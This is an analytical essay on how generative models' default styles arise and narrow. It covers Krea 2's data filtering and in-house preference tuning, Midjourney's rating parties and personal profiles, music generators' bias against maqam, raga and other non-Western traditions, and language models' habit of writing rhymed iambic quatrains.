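FLUX.1 Krea was built on another company's model. In May 2026, Krea launched Krea 2, which it trained from scratch. In the launch post, Krea (2026) complained that most image models give users something "polished, safe, and nice". In June, the company published a detailed account of the training, which shows many of the points where its taste shaped the model.

Lee, Millon and colleagues argue in *Krea 2 Technical Report* that selecting images by aesthetic score introduces hidden biases, since a model may treat deliberate motion blur as a fault. Krea uses such scores in the later stages of pretraining, but only to drop images of extremely poor quality. It doesn't show the model high-scoring images more often. The report doesn't give the threshold, so it's hard to tell how many blurred or murky photographs were kept.

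They also argue that a bad picture can be useful if its caption describes it accurately. The model then learns what the fault looks like, and users can avoid it.

Krea used no AI-generated images in pretraining and built classifiers to remove them. Lee and colleagues found that even a small proportion of such images biased the model's output, because generated images are easier to learn from than real ones. This policy keeps other companies' styles out of the early training data. Later stages do use generated images, comparing ones that Krea 2 itself has made.

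A filter for technical faults may also have affected style. Early versions of Krea 2 tended to produce flat-coloured backgrounds and unwanted borders, so the team removed training images that encouraged these faults, using measures such as the variety of colours and the share of pure white or black pixels. A Chinese ink painting with large areas of blank paper, a woodcut or a minimalist poster could fail such a test. The team also used other classifiers, which may have kept some of these pictures in the training data.

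Krea tried to keep rare subjects. The team ranked English Wikipedia articles by how prominently other articles link to them, kept the top 90%, and removed topics that a picture can't show. It then searched its captions for the remaining concepts, about five million, and gave priority to images whose captions mentioned rare ones. This protects a style of painting that has an English article and is named in captions, but it may not protect a regional style discussed mainly in Bengali or Yoruba.

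After this broad training, the team fine-tuned the model on a small set of hand-picked, "highly aesthetic" images. It trained separate versions for different visual domains and merged them into one. Merging brought smaller gains in later stages because improvements to one version conflicted with improvements to another. Krea had warned in 2025 against mixing different tastes, and a single model for every domain has a similar problem even when one company chooses all the images.

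### In-house judgements and the prompt expander

Krea trained its model on preferences in two stages, first using a large set of automatically generated preference pairs and then using only human choices. It collected these choices "entirely in house" from people who knew the model's strengths, weaknesses and quirks. Such raters can notice a recurring fault that a newcomer would miss, but they may also have grown used to the quirks, or tired of them, in ways that ordinary users have not.

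Even careful choices can have odd effects. Direct preference optimisation, the method that skips a separate reward model, rewards a widening gap between the preferred picture and the rejected one. Suppose that training halves the probability of the preferred picture and cuts that of the rejected one to a tenth. The method counts this as progress because

β × (log 0.5 − log 0.1) = β × log 5

which is positive, although the preferred picture has become rarer. The lost probability goes to pictures that may never have been shown to a rater. Lee and colleagues saw both probabilities fall with several datasets, and the model eventually produced fine-grained visual artifacts. They changed the method to limit the problem.

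The final stage used four rewards: one for general aesthetics, one for following the prompt, one for rendering text and one for avoiding malformed limbs and similar faults. HPSv3 combines several of these qualities in a single score. The team built the aesthetic reward by training an open vision-language model on the data from the preference stage, so the in-house choices shaped Krea 2 in both stages. The aesthetic reward still uses one score for beauty in every style. If Krea's raters disagreed about fashion photography and minimalist drawing, the reward model would average their tastes too.

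Krea also trained its own prompt expander and rewarded it for producing attractive images while staying faithful to the user's request. Lee and colleagues warn that such a language model can settle on "a single safe, high-reward house style", so they added a diversity reward, which compares the images made for the same prompt and favours sets whose images differ. When they reduced its weight during training, the images quickly became less varied once the weight was too small, so they kept the reward active throughout.

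That experience suggests averaging is only part of the reason for uniform images. Krea had already chosen its own data and raters, and its prompt expander still drifted towards one style. Any reward model gives some style the highest score, and a generator trained hard enough to maximise that score will keep producing that style, whether the score is based on the ratings of one person or a million. But Lee and colleagues publish no figures for the experiment. Their diversity measure may also reward a change of subject or layout as much as a change of style.

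An advantage of Krea's approach is that the same small organisation chose the fine-tuning images, compared the outputs and decided what counted as too uniform, so the stages were less likely to work against each other. The approach also hasn't made the model unpopular. Lee and colleagues report that Krea 2 was among the top ten on the text-to-image leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, and second among models from independent labs.

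The weakness is that very few people set the standard. In *A New Krea*, Perez and Rodriguez put the company's staff at 17 in 2025, when it had more than 20 million users. The default suits users who share the team's taste better than an average of all users' tastes could, but users with different tastes have no say in it.

Krea has since given users more ways to express their own taste. *K2 Studio* describes a workspace, still in beta, where users build "taste profiles" from liked and disliked images, reference pictures, short style tags and longer comments. Teams can share these profiles. Because part of a profile is in words, a user can write "no soft light" even if every picture on the screen has soft light. Users can also read the rules in a profile and remove any that are wrong.

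Krea's next model, Krea 3, is designed for image editing. gen-ai.news' *Krea launched Krea 3 for fast and precise image editing* (2026) dates the launch to 15 October. Krea promises on the product page that the model "changes only what you ask", and has also published a technical report on it. An existing photograph already supplies most of the lighting, composition and style, so the company's taste affects the result less than when someone types "a portrait of a woman". Krea 3 therefore doesn't replace Krea 2's approach to a default style.

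### How Midjourney's users shape its default style

The Decoder's *Midjourney's new personalized image feature lets you generate images* reports Midjourney's 2024 explanation that its model filled in details missing from a prompt according to the combined preferences and biases of its community.

Midjourney collects these preferences partly through "rating parties". In its *V7 Rating Party*, users see two images at a time, made from random prompts by other users, and pick the more beautiful one according to their "own personal aesthetic taste". They can skip a pair if they aren't sure. Unlike HPSv3's annotators, they don't have to agree with a panel of artists before their votes count.

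The question still favours some kinds of work, because someone may admire a photograph of a ruined street for its bleakness yet call a sunset more beautiful. The photography contests behind the LAION predictor had a similar problem with themes such as "Despair".

Midjourney uses the ratings to improve its general model as well as personal profiles. In *V8.1 Updates*, it tells users that their ratings are helping to improve the quality of the next version, V8.2. It also asks raters to fill in a demographic survey, which it uses to balance the default style across the different kinds of people in its community.

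Such balancing can change which picture wins. Suppose that group A supplies 80% of the ratings but makes up only half of Midjourney's users. Its members choose picture X over picture Y 70% of the time, while members of group B choose X 20% of the time. Without balancing, X wins with 60% of the votes:

0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.60

If both groups count equally, X loses with 45%:

0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.45

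Midjourney hasn't explained how it does the balancing, so this is only an illustration. Even with balancing, there is still one default, and in this example most of group A would dislike it. The method can only correct for characteristics that the survey covers, and the users as a whole may not resemble people who have never used Midjourney.

Midjourney also decides how much weight to give its own taste relative to the user's instructions. Community release notes for V8.1, in Prompt FAQs' *v8.1...* (2026), describe the model as "balanced toward AESTHETICS at a small cost to ADHERENCE" compared with the test version. For users who want the model to follow their prompts more closely, Midjourney recommends a setting called Raw, which removes the default styling.

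### Personal profiles

A profile applies one user's choices to that user's pictures, so the fashion enthusiast and the minimalist don't have to share a style that both can tolerate. Midjourney's *Profiles and Moodboards* says that a profile needs 40 ratings to start and should be fairly stable by 200. It keeps improving up to 2,000, but users should no longer need 10,000. They can keep several profiles, so an illustrator can use one with soft colours for a children's book and another with harsh colours for a crime novel.

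A setting called stylize controls how strongly the profile affects a picture. Midjourney's *Personalization*, written for version 6, gives a range from 0 to 1,000 and a default of 100. Each profile also has a code that other people can add to their prompts to apply its owner's taste to their own pictures.

Midjourney gave personalisation a much larger role with V8, which it released for testing in March 2026. *V8 Alpha* told users that the default style was unfinished and strongly encouraged them to use their profiles, even with stylize at 1,000. For photographs or a plainer look, it recommended Raw or reference images. To use the later V8.1, users must first unlock a "global" profile. Despite its name, this profile belongs to one person, as niji・journey's *Introducing personalization on mobile!* (2025) explains.

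Midjourney's *Version 8.2* says that the newer model understands personal taste much better, especially for users with many ratings, but gives no measurements. A simple test would be to hide each user's last hundred choices and compare how well the old and new profiles predict them.

A profile built from ratings can only reflect choices among the pictures Midjourney shows. If no Mughal miniatures appear, a user can't show that they like them. If the only ones that appear look like glossy fantasy illustrations, a user who knows the tradition may reject them, and the profile could then move further away from miniatures. Midjourney says that V8.2 has a much larger and improved pool of images for building profiles, which should make miniatures more likely to appear. However, users who know the tradition may still reject them unless the new pictures are faithful to it.

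Moodboards let users get around this by uploading pictures from anywhere. Someone could fill a moodboard with photographs of real miniatures instead of searching for good ones in Midjourney's selection. The result would still depend on whether the model can make such pictures.

### What a choice between two unrelated pictures reveals

The pseudonymous writer Gwern rated 5,445 pairs in about a week, before V7 came out, and then criticised the process in detail. The resulting profile helped counter Midjourney's usual look, which Gwern described as very colourful pictures of single, centred figures, often sexualised women. But ratings after the first 400 or so seemed to make little difference.

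Gwern's main objection was that the two pictures in a pair were usually unrelated. One pair might contain a photograph of a swimsuit model and an abstract painting. A rater who picks the painting might dislike swimsuits, photographs in general, or that particular photograph. Gwern would rather compare pictures that differ only in style.

Many of the answers were also easy to predict. Information theory measures how much an answer reveals in bits. If the system considers both answers equally likely, the choice reveals one bit. If it is already 95% sure of the answer, the choice reveals on average

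−0.95 × log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 × log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.29 bits

so one uncertain comparison is worth more than three predictable ones. Gwern guessed that 50 well-chosen comparisons might produce a better profile than 1,500 of Midjourney's.

Unrelated pairs can still be useful. Someone who picks paintings over photographs of swimsuits, dinners and office buildings probably prefers paintings, even if no single choice proves it. Closely matched pairs are better for finer distinctions, such as how much contrast a person likes, but showing only matched paintings would never reveal that someone prefers photographs. It would make sense to start with very different pictures and then move to similar ones. At least one round of the V7 rating party deliberately paired very different images to calibrate personalisation.

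Another user, replying to Gwern, reported a better experience. They had rated about 2,000 images, most of them unappealing, but found that their profile still captured some important tastes, including a hard-to-describe sense of narrative detail. Neither user compared images without knowing which ones used the profile, so both accounts are weak evidence of how well the profiles worked. The objection may also apply less to newer versions, since Geeky Gadgets reports that V8 users build profiles by selecting images from a grid.

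Gwern also noticed that after many ratings, it took effort not to pick the glossy, competent and unoriginal picture. Better pairs might not solve this problem. So even when Midjourney asks for personal taste, tired raters may give it something closer to average taste.

Gwern also questioned the goal of winning most comparisons. Suppose one generator's pictures always score 6 out of 10, while 95% of another's score 3 and the other 5% score 9. The first wins 95% of single comparisons. But an artist who makes 100 pictures with the second has a 99.4% chance of getting at least one that scores 9, and would be better off using it. Krea's in-house comparisons could have the same problem if its raters also judge one picture against another.

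### What the companies don't disclose about their raters

The Krea 2 report doesn't give the number of in-house raters, their backgrounds, their nationalities or how often they agreed. Midjourney hasn't published the results of its demographic survey or said how many people supply most of its ratings. Gwern found it easy to rank among the day's most active raters, which suggests that there may not have been many active raters. If so, a small group could have strongly influenced the default style. In Simulacra Aesthetic Captions, a few people supplied most of the ratings.

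Either company could publish a breakdown of its raters without identifying anyone, as HPDv2's developers did. For Midjourney, the most useful figures would be the share of ratings that come from its most active users and how much each group in its survey approves of the default style. For Krea, a useful figure would be how often two of its raters choose the same picture. If its own staff disagree, Krea would also have to average their tastes.

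## Music generators and traditions outside Western pop

Some music generators work with a fixed set of notes, and many traditions use pitches outside that set. Image generators don't have the same limit with colour, since even one that has never learned Mughal painting can put any colour anywhere in a picture.

### Pitches between the piano keys

Musicians measure the distance between two pitches in cents, where f₁ and f₂ are the frequencies:

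cents = 1200 × log₂(f₂ / f₁)

An octave is a doubling of frequency and spans 1,200 cents. Western equal temperament, the tuning of a modern piano, divides it into 12 equal steps of 100 cents. A minor third is 300 cents and a major third is 400. Arabic music also uses a neutral third of about 350 cents, though its exact size varies between regions and players. A system limited to 100-cent steps must play 300 or 400 cents instead. Either choice is off by about 50 cents, the largest error possible when rounding to the nearest step.

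Rounding can also turn one scale into another. Arabic musicians organise melodies by maqam, a mode with its own pitches, ornaments and resting notes. The second note of maqam bayati lies halfway between two piano keys, and *MazzikaAI* (Du, Abdeljaouad and colleagues, 2026) calls it the mode's "expressive soul". Rounding that note up gives bayati the same notes as the Western natural minor scale, and rounding it down produces the Phrygian mode. Listeners raised on Western tuning may hear the original note as out of tune, though cross-cultural experiments on consonance and rhythm suggest that such reactions may not be universal.

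Symbolic models write notes, often in MIDI, a format that gives each piano key a whole number. Middle C is 60 and the next key is 61, with nothing in between. A separate pitch-bend message can store a quarter tone, but a model trained only on key numbers can't learn from it. *Who Gets Heard?* (2025) argues that MIDI builds in Western assumptions about rhythm as well as pitch. These assumptions disadvantage music without a regular beat and music in which several performers play their own versions of one melody at once. Mehta, Chauhan and Choudhury (2024), in *Missing Melodies*, found that about 51% of the music generation papers they surveyed used symbolic models.

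Audio models such as Suno generate the sound itself, so they can produce any frequency, but they learn from recordings which pitches are likely. If nearly every third in the training data is close to 300 or 400 cents, the model will seldom produce one at 350. Mehta and colleagues warn that Suno may round Arabic quarter tones to the nearest Western pitch, and that its imitation of a raga, the melodic framework of an Indian classical piece, may sound like a Western pop melody played on a sitar. They published audio examples but didn't measure how often either problem occurs.

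### What the research datasets contain

*Missing Melodies* looked for the cause in the data. Mehta and colleagues examined 152 papers that introduced music datasets, totaling over a million hours of audio. They took the genre and region from each paper or, for datasets over 10,000 hours, from the labels on individual files. They left out 5,772 hours for which the genre and region were not stated. They found that music from the Global South makes up 14.6% of the total.

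| Region | Hours | Share | Group |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Europe | 6,128 | 53.4% | North |
| East Asia | 2,818 | 24.5% | North |
| America, except Latin America | 922 | 8.0% | North |
| South Asia | 589 | 5.1% | South |
| Middle East | 570 | 5.0% | South |
| Latin America | 333 | 2.9% | South |
| Central Asia | 57 | 0.5% | South |
| Oceania | 42 | 0.4% | South |
| Africa | 28 | 0.2% | South |

The hours labeled by region total only about 11,500, roughly 1% of the million, and the Global South accounts for 14.1% of them, slightly below the published figure. The other 99% evidently has a genre label but no region. It includes about 228,000 hours of pop and 187,000 of rock, but only 23,000 of folk. If most of that pop and rock is American or British, the Global South's share of the full million hours could be far below 14%.

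Counting East Asia with the Global North makes sense for wealth and research funding, but it groups Beijing opera with country music. Counting it with the Global South instead would raise the South's share of the labelled hours from 14% to 39%. African music is scarce under either grouping, with 28 labelled hours for a continent of more than a billion people.

These are research datasets, so they may not resemble the data used to train commercial generators. Researchers have to study those generators through the songs they produce.

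### Songs from four commercial generators

*Bias beyond Borders* introduced GlobalDISCO, a dataset of about 73,000 tracks made in 2025 with Suno, Udio, Mureka and Riffusion. The tracks cover 79 countries and 147 languages. The researchers collected profiles of about 9,300 artists, with a limit of 374 per country so that the United States would not dominate. Google's Gemini turned each profile into a short description of the artist's style and new lyrics, and each generator made a song from them. The researchers then compared the songs with about 93,000 real recordings from the same artists' most viewed tracks.

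Their first measure was Fréchet Audio Distance (FAD). An embedding model turns every recording into a list of numbers, as CLIP does for pictures. FAD then treats the real recordings and the generated ones as two clouds of points and compares the clouds' centres and shapes:

FAD = |m₁ − m₂|² + trace(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the average embeddings, and C₁ and C₂ describe how the numbers vary together within each set. If each recording had just one number, the formula would reduce to

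FAD = (m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)²

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations. Suppose that real ghazals average 5 with a standard deviation of 2. Generated ghazals that average 8 with the same spread have an FAD of 9. Generated ghazals that average 5 with a standard deviation of 1 have an FAD of 1, because they are too much alike. The measure therefore picks up both the wrong sound and a lack of variety, but it can't say whether any particular song is good.

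The second measure, Kernel Audio Distance (KAD), uses the similarity k between pairs of recordings:

KAD = average k(generated, generated) + average k(real, real) − 2 × average k(generated, real)

Unlike FAD, KAD doesn't assume that the clouds of embeddings have a bell-curve shape. The table shows average KAD scores for eight of the 13 regions, calculated with one of the three embedding models. Lower scores mean that the generated songs are closer to real recordings from the region.

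| Region | Mureka | Suno | Udio | Riffusion |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Northern America | 8.9 | 6.6 | 5.8 | 3.3 |
| Western Europe | 11.0 | 7.4 | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| Latin America | 10.8 | 7.8 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Western Asia | 14.1 | 10.3 | 8.3 | 6.3 |
| Eastern Asia | 14.5 | 11.3 | 7.9 | 9.2 |
| Southern Asia | 15.7 | 14.9 | 7.2 | 7.1 |
| Northern Africa | 14.7 | 12.0 | 9.1 | 6.8 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 15.5 | 12.4 | 9.6 | 9.8 |

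All four generators came closer to real music from Northern America than from Africa or Asia. Suno's distance for Sub-Saharan Africa was nearly twice its distance for Northern America. FAD and the other embedding models showed a similar pattern. The generators did about as badly on East Asia as on Western Asia, although *Missing Melodies* groups East Asia with the well-represented North.

The pattern was less clearly geographical when the researchers compared genres. K-pop and southern hip hop scored about as well as mainstream genres. Soukous, a Central African dance music, scored badly, but so did opera and Australian pub rock. How much of a genre's music is online probably matters more than whether the genre is Western.

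The researchers also measured how far the generated songs in the six worst-scoring regional genres were from real pop and rock. Mureka's songs in five of the six genres were closer to pop and rock than to real recordings of the requested genre. Suno had the same problem with opera and ghazals. Listeners confirmed that some tracks sounded more like a mainstream genre than like the artist they were based on. But the researchers had picked those tracks as examples of the problem, so the tracks don't show how common it is.

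### What the distances can miss

The style prompts were short and in English. For a Turkish band, Gemini wrote a list of genres, including Turkish folk and Sufi music, followed by "Male vocals, vocal harmonies" and a note on the lyrics. The prompt named no makam (the Turkish counterpart of maqam), rhythmic cycle or instrument. A Turkish musician would probably have written a more detailed prompt. Some of the regional gap may therefore come from the generators' defaults rather than their abilities. Gemini also wrote the lyrics, and awkward lyrics in a language it handles poorly could make the singing less natural.

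The embedding models have their own bias. According to Mehta and colleagues, PANN, one of the three used for GlobalDISCO, was trained on a collection in which guitar had a 44% share and sitar 1.35%. *Universal Music Representations?* (2025) tested five audio models on six collections of music from around the world. The models did better than earlier ones, but their performance on non-Western music dropped when they had only a few examples to learn from.

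It's hard to know which way this bias pushes the regional scores. An embedding model that can't tell one raga from another may place a clumsy imitation close to real performances, which would make the generator look better than it is. The model may also be sensitive to the sound of an old microphone or a noisy room, which would make the generator look worse. Agreement between three embedding models is only modest reassurance if all three were trained mostly on Western music.

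Distance from existing recordings is also an odd measure of good music. A dull copy might be closer to the most popular older ghazal recordings than a fine new ghazal with a modern studio sound. A useful baseline would be the distance between two sets of real ghazals by different singers. If a generator's songs were no further from real recordings than that, a large distance would be little cause for concern.

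GlobalDISCO used Suno v4, Udio v1.5 and other versions from 2025. Regional comparisons of the 2026 versions are hard to find, so the size of the current gap is uncertain.

### Who decides that a song is good

Developers also use models that score a single song, much as the LAION predictor scores a single picture. *Meta Audiobox Aesthetics* (Tjandra, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's version and cites LAION's work as a precedent. Raters scored about 97,000 clips of speech, sound effects and music from 1 to 10 on production quality, production complexity, enjoyment and usefulness. Three people rated each clip.

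Tjandra and colleagues hired 158 raters through an outside company. To qualify, applicants had to give quality and complexity scores that correlated with experts' scores at 0.7 or higher. The researchers did not test enjoyment scores this way, so people with unusual musical taste could pass. HPSv3's test, by contrast, screened out applicants who disagreed with the artists. Tjandra and colleagues describe their raters as representing the general public but don't give their countries or musical backgrounds.

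The written guidelines still contain aesthetic norms. Under these guidelines, recordings with high production quality should be clear and crisp, without hissing or buzzing. This makes sense when the noise comes from faulty equipment, but some instruments are meant to buzz. The tanpura, the lute that provides the drone in Hindustani music, is built to do so, and players of the Zimbabwean mbira often attach shells or bottle tops to make it rattle. A rater who has never heard these instruments might mark them down for it.

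To score usefulness, raters had to imagine making popular videos for YouTube or Instagram. A catchy 20-second tune suits that purpose better than the slow opening of a raga. Most clips were 10 to 30 seconds long, so raters couldn't judge how a long performance develops.

Tjandra and colleagues then used the production quality score to train music generators on about 18,000 hours of licensed recordings. In one version, they discarded the lower-scoring half of the data. In others, they kept all the recordings, as LACON does with images, and added the score to each text prompt so that users could later ask for high quality. Listeners preferred the filtered version to the original by a net 21 percentage points, and the best prompted version by 46.

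Another common scorer, *SongEval* (2025), rates complete songs. Sixteen professional annotators with musical backgrounds rated 2,399 songs on coherence, memorability, natural breathing and phrasing in the vocals, clear structure and overall musicality. The songs are in English and Chinese and mostly AI-generated, according to *Song Aesthetics Evaluation with Multi-Stem Attention and Hierarchical Uncertainty Modeling* (2026). *The ICASSP 2026 Automatic Song Aesthetics Evaluation Challenge* (2026), a research competition, gave entrants SongEval's ratings as training data and its model as the baseline.

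### Genre as a shortcut for quality

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Genre Bias or Aesthetic Perception?* that SongEval's model scores songs partly by genre. The 1,131 pop songs in its training data had an average rating of 3.50 out of 5, while the 67 jazz songs averaged 2.44 and the 262 classical songs 2.73. Only 16 songs were labeled "world", a category that includes traditions as different as soukous and ghazals. They averaged 3.23, but 16 songs are too few to show much about any of those traditions.

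The low ratings for jazz may have been fair, since most of the songs came from AI generators, which may have been bad at jazz. But the ratings become a problem when SongEval, a model trained on them, scores real jazz. Zhang and colleagues tested SongEval on real recordings, with equal numbers from each of ten genres. In one collection, pop averaged around 3.5 and jazz less than 2.5. The researchers also trained a simple classifier to measure how much a recording resembled pop. In two collections, its results correlated with SongEval's scores at 0.81 and 0.88.

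Such a correlation can't prove the scores wrong, because people might also prefer the pop recordings. When comparing one pop and one classical piece, SongEval's model picked pop 81% of the time and people picked it 67% of the time. For pop against jazz, the figures were 62% and 46%, but these percentages could come from as few as 13 pairs. The gap for jazz was much larger in a second dataset, 80% against 25%, but its preference labels were machine-generated.

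Developers who use such a score as a reward can pass its bias on to a generator, and preference training can exaggerate that bias, as in the earlier example of the warm and grainy portraits. A generator asked for "a song for a quiet evening" might then nearly always produce pop, even though nobody decided that it should.

Zhang and colleagues retrained the scorer to give more weight to its largest errors, so that a song with twice the error counted eight times as much. They also penalised differences in accuracy between genres. The correlations with pop fell to 0.62 and 0.68, and the scorer matched people's choices in 71.5% of pairs, up from 68.7%. It now rated pop above jazz exactly as often as people did. But the share of pairs in which it rated pop above classical rose to 84%, further from people's 67%.

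The retraining also leaves the annotators' ratings unchanged. If the annotators undervalued a style, a model that predicts their ratings equally well for every genre will undervalue it too. Zhang and colleagues accept that more varied and balanced ratings are still essential.

### Teaching a generator ragas and makams

One way to fill gaps in a generator's training is to train it further on the missing music. Mehta, Chauhan and Choudhury (2025), in *Exploring Adapter Design Tradeoffs for Low Resource Music Generation*, did this with two open models, MusicGen and Mustango, using about 209 hours of Hindustani classical music and 157 hours of Turkish makam music. An earlier experiment by the same group had mixed results.

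The researchers trained adapters, small sets of new parameters added to a model whose original parameters stay fixed. This takes much less computation than retraining the whole model and is less likely to erase what it has already learned. Adapters in MusicGen's middle layers ruined the output, often producing loud beeps or static, while those in the final layers added ornaments and microtones and kept the music coherent. Adapters with about 40 million parameters worked well, but larger ones often did worse.

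The training prompts were far more specific than GlobalDISCO's. One was for tanpura, tabla, voice and harmonium in the raga Bhairavi and the rhythmic cycle teental. A user who knows those words can then ask for a particular raga, which might fail with a model trained only on captions like "80s pop track with bassy drums and synth".

A music expert and an avid listener then compared clips from the adapted models. They preferred a version of MusicGen for Hindustani music. They praised Mustango's vocal ornaments and how closely it followed the prompt, but found its pitch and rhythm unstable. Yet Mustango had the better (lower) FAD, at 6.4 for its best version compared with 10.0 for the preferred MusicGen. Mehta and colleagues suggest that Mustango scored better because its output was more varied, while MusicGen kept repeating a few instruments and melodies.

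In the listening test, the two judges compared clarity, pleasantness and freedom from unwanted artifacts, but nobody formally checked whether a piece followed the requested raga, so a clear, pleasant clip in the wrong raga could win. The judges also compared the adapted models only with each other, so the test didn't measure how much the training improved on the original models.

Further training can also improve the embedding models. *CultureMERT* (2025) describes doing this with music from several traditions, including makam and Carnatic music, the classical music of South India. Training on either of those two helped with the other, and training on Carnatic music also helped with Hindustani music. Researchers may therefore not need a huge collection for every tradition, at least among related ones.

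### Asking for quarter tones

*MazzikaAI* changes the prompt and leaves the generator unchanged. As someone plays a keyboard, the system continually rewrites a prompt based on their playing, and Google's Lyria RealTime uses it to generate a live accompaniment. The prompt lists the notes of the maqam, including the quarter tones, along with its ornaments and resting notes, and includes an instruction to avoid Western tonality. Du and colleagues replayed the same performances with and without these instructions. The accompaniment contained significantly more quarter tones when the instructions were included.

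Lyria can play notes that fall between the piano keys, and it does so more often when given detailed instructions. That supports the suspicion that short prompts understate what generators can do. It doesn't show that the model can play a maqam well, since a melody can have quarter tones in the wrong places. Two expert musicians who tried the system found that its main remaining weakness was staying on the beat with them.

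The system also has a Western default. Its percussion is always in 4/4 time, although Arabic music has many other rhythmic cycles, such as the ten-beat samai. A user without expert knowledge couldn't write such prompts, so someone who knows the tradition has to write the rules first, as Du and colleagues did for six maqams.

### What trained musicians hear

In *Exploring LLMs for South Asian Music Understanding and Generation*, Kader, Sazzad and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could write Bengali songs in the styles of Rabindranath Tagore and Kazi Nazrul Islam. The models wrote in ABC notation, which represents notes as plain text. Three annotators with formal musical training and knowledge of both repertoires judged 20 songs from each of nine models.

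Even the best model produced the right style in only eight of 20 songs (40%). With so few songs, its true rate could be between about 22% and 61%. Many of the songs were well formed as notation, and the automatic measures did not detect that the style was wrong.

Kader and colleagues also gave 33 models 504 multiple-choice questions about South Asian music. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 85% to 90% correctly. Most open models scored between 23% and 40%, and random guessing would score 25%. A model can therefore answer many questions about ragas correctly, but strong models still struggle to write convincing songs. A newer model with a fuller prompt might do better, since Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from 2025 and the annotators judged songs from prompts that gave the structure but little guidance on style.

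Listening tests for mainstream generators are larger but assess different qualities. For *YuE2*, a music generator described in September 2026, 62 paid listeners made 3,602 comparisons without knowing which system had made each song. The listeners had conservatory training or a background in audio AI research, and some came from the Central, Shanghai and Xinghai conservatories in China. They judged overall quality, musicality, match with the prompt, audio quality, vocals and accompaniment. An expert could consider a tradition's rules when judging musicality, but the test had no separate question about them.

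Musical training also doesn't make someone an expert in every tradition. A conservatory pianist may be no better than anyone else at judging a ghazal. *MuQ-Eval* (2026), another automatic scorer, learned from the judgements of one group of experts, and its developers warn that those judgements may not apply to all musical traditions.

*The Moving Drone* (2026), a project built around its first author's practice of Hindustani music, objects to the benchmark criteria themselves. It questions why they put so much weight on high fidelity and realism when music is a practice that communities have shaped over centuries. Fidelity still matters, because listeners need to hear a sitar rather than static. But once a generator can produce clean sound, further gains in fidelity are weak evidence that it has learned the raga.

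To separate these questions, researchers could ask Suno for a ghazal twice, once using only the word "ghazal" and once specifying the raga, rhythmic cycle, instruments and verse form. Ghazal singers and ordinary pop listeners could then rate both songs, first on how much they enjoyed them and then on whether they were good ghazals. If the singers approved only of the second song, Suno would be able to make a good ghazal but not do so by default. If the pop listeners enjoyed the first song more, their votes would help keep that default in place.

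## Poetry generators and their default verse form

When a user asks only for "a poem", the language model determines its length, rhyme, meter and stanza breaks. Researchers can count all of these, so a default verse form is easier to measure than a default lighting or mood. Many traditions also have explicit rules for their forms, and a program or a trained reader can check whether a poem follows them.

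### Rhymed quatrains in English

Walsh, Preus and Gronski (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Poetic Style?*, made the first large count. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write 5,760 English poems in 24 forms or styles on about 40 subjects. One of the 24 was simply "a poem". They compared these with 3,692 poems from the websites of the Poetry Foundation and the Academy of American Poets.

| | Published poems | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
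|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Poems with at least one four-line stanza | 18% | 70% | 63% |
| Share of stanzas with four lines | 17% | 67% | 60% |
| Poems with at least one end rhyme | 65% | 90% | 90% |
| Average share of lines that rhyme | 29% | 64% | 65% |

Five of the forms usually contain quatrains (four-line stanzas): the ballad, common measure, the pantoum, the villanelle and the quatrain itself. These forms make up 21% of the models' poems and 10% of the published ones, a difference that explains only a small part of the gap in quatrain use.

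The researchers also checked the metre of a sample by hand. Just under 40% of the published poems were mainly iambic, meaning that unstressed and stressed syllables alternate, as in "upon the hill". Among the generated poems, 74% of GPT-3.5's and 53% of GPT-4's were mainly iambic. The models' vocabulary was narrow too, with "echo" or "whisper" appearing in 75% of GPT-4's poems.

Both models could produce other forms. GPT-4's sonnets almost always had 14 lines, which made them more regular than the published ones. Bino A. Realuyo, for example, ends a 15-line poem with the words "a rebellion, the fifteenth line of a sonnet".

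GPT-4 sometimes wrote in its default verse form even when asked for another. A limerick has five lines that rhyme AABBA, with two unstressed syllables before each stressed one. When asked for a limerick of social commentary, GPT-4 wrote five mostly iambic quatrains that rhymed AABB.

### Poems that rhyme against instructions

In *Cultural Collapse*, Heuser (2025) had nine models, including versions of Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Llama, write 15,018 poems from 22 prompts. Heuser counted a poem as rhymed if at least 40% of its lines rhymed exactly. When the prompt didn't mention rhyme, 95% of the poems rhymed, and no model fell below 93%.

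When the prompt called for unrhymed verse, 53% of the poems still rhymed. The rate was highest for Gemini Pro, at 88%, followed by the open model OLMo 2, at 83%. It was 50% for Claude models, 36% for ChatGPT models, 31% for DeepSeek and 25% for Llama.

These figures probably overstate how often models ignore a plain instruction. Three of the eight prompts asked for free verse, blank verse (unrhymed lines in a regular metre) or a poem in the style of Walt Whitman, without mentioning rhyme. All the models except ChatGPT tended to rhyme when asked for blank verse, and Heuser suggests that they hadn't learned the form well. A user could avoid that problem by writing "no rhyme", unless the model ignores those words too.

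Metre can be just as hard to change. In *TrochAIc*, Glaser (2025) compared GPT-4o's blank verse with more than 100,000 lines of eighteenth-century iambic pentameter, which has ten syllables to a line. Human poets often left out an expected stress, and 41% of their lines had three unstressed syllables in a row, compared with only 5% of GPT-4o's. Poets also commonly reverse the stress on the first two syllables, as in "Tell me the truth". When Glaser asked GPT-4o for such reversals, it used them less often.

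These tests cover only models from 2025 or earlier. Comparable counts for 2026 models don't seem to exist yet, and current systems may follow such requests better.

### Popular verse, training data and raters

Glaser describes the default verse form as a "vaguely English-American ballad stanza". Its iambic beat is typical of English verse, but rhymed four-line poems are much more widespread, since Chinese, Persian and Malay poets have written them for centuries.

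The default is also very different from what Western literary editors publish now. In Heuser's historical collections, between 84% and 91% of poems rhymed until the late nineteenth century. The share then fell to 70%, then to 14% in the early twentieth century and 4% among postwar poets. An American poetry magazine editor might therefore find the default as foreign as a reader of Urdu ghazals would.

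ChatGPT's default verse is much closer to hymns, greeting cards and children's books than to the poems Walsh and colleagues compared it with. They warn that those poems over-represent prestigious work, while ChatGPT may have learned from more popular verse. Comparing its poems with song lyrics or greeting cards would probably show a smaller gap.

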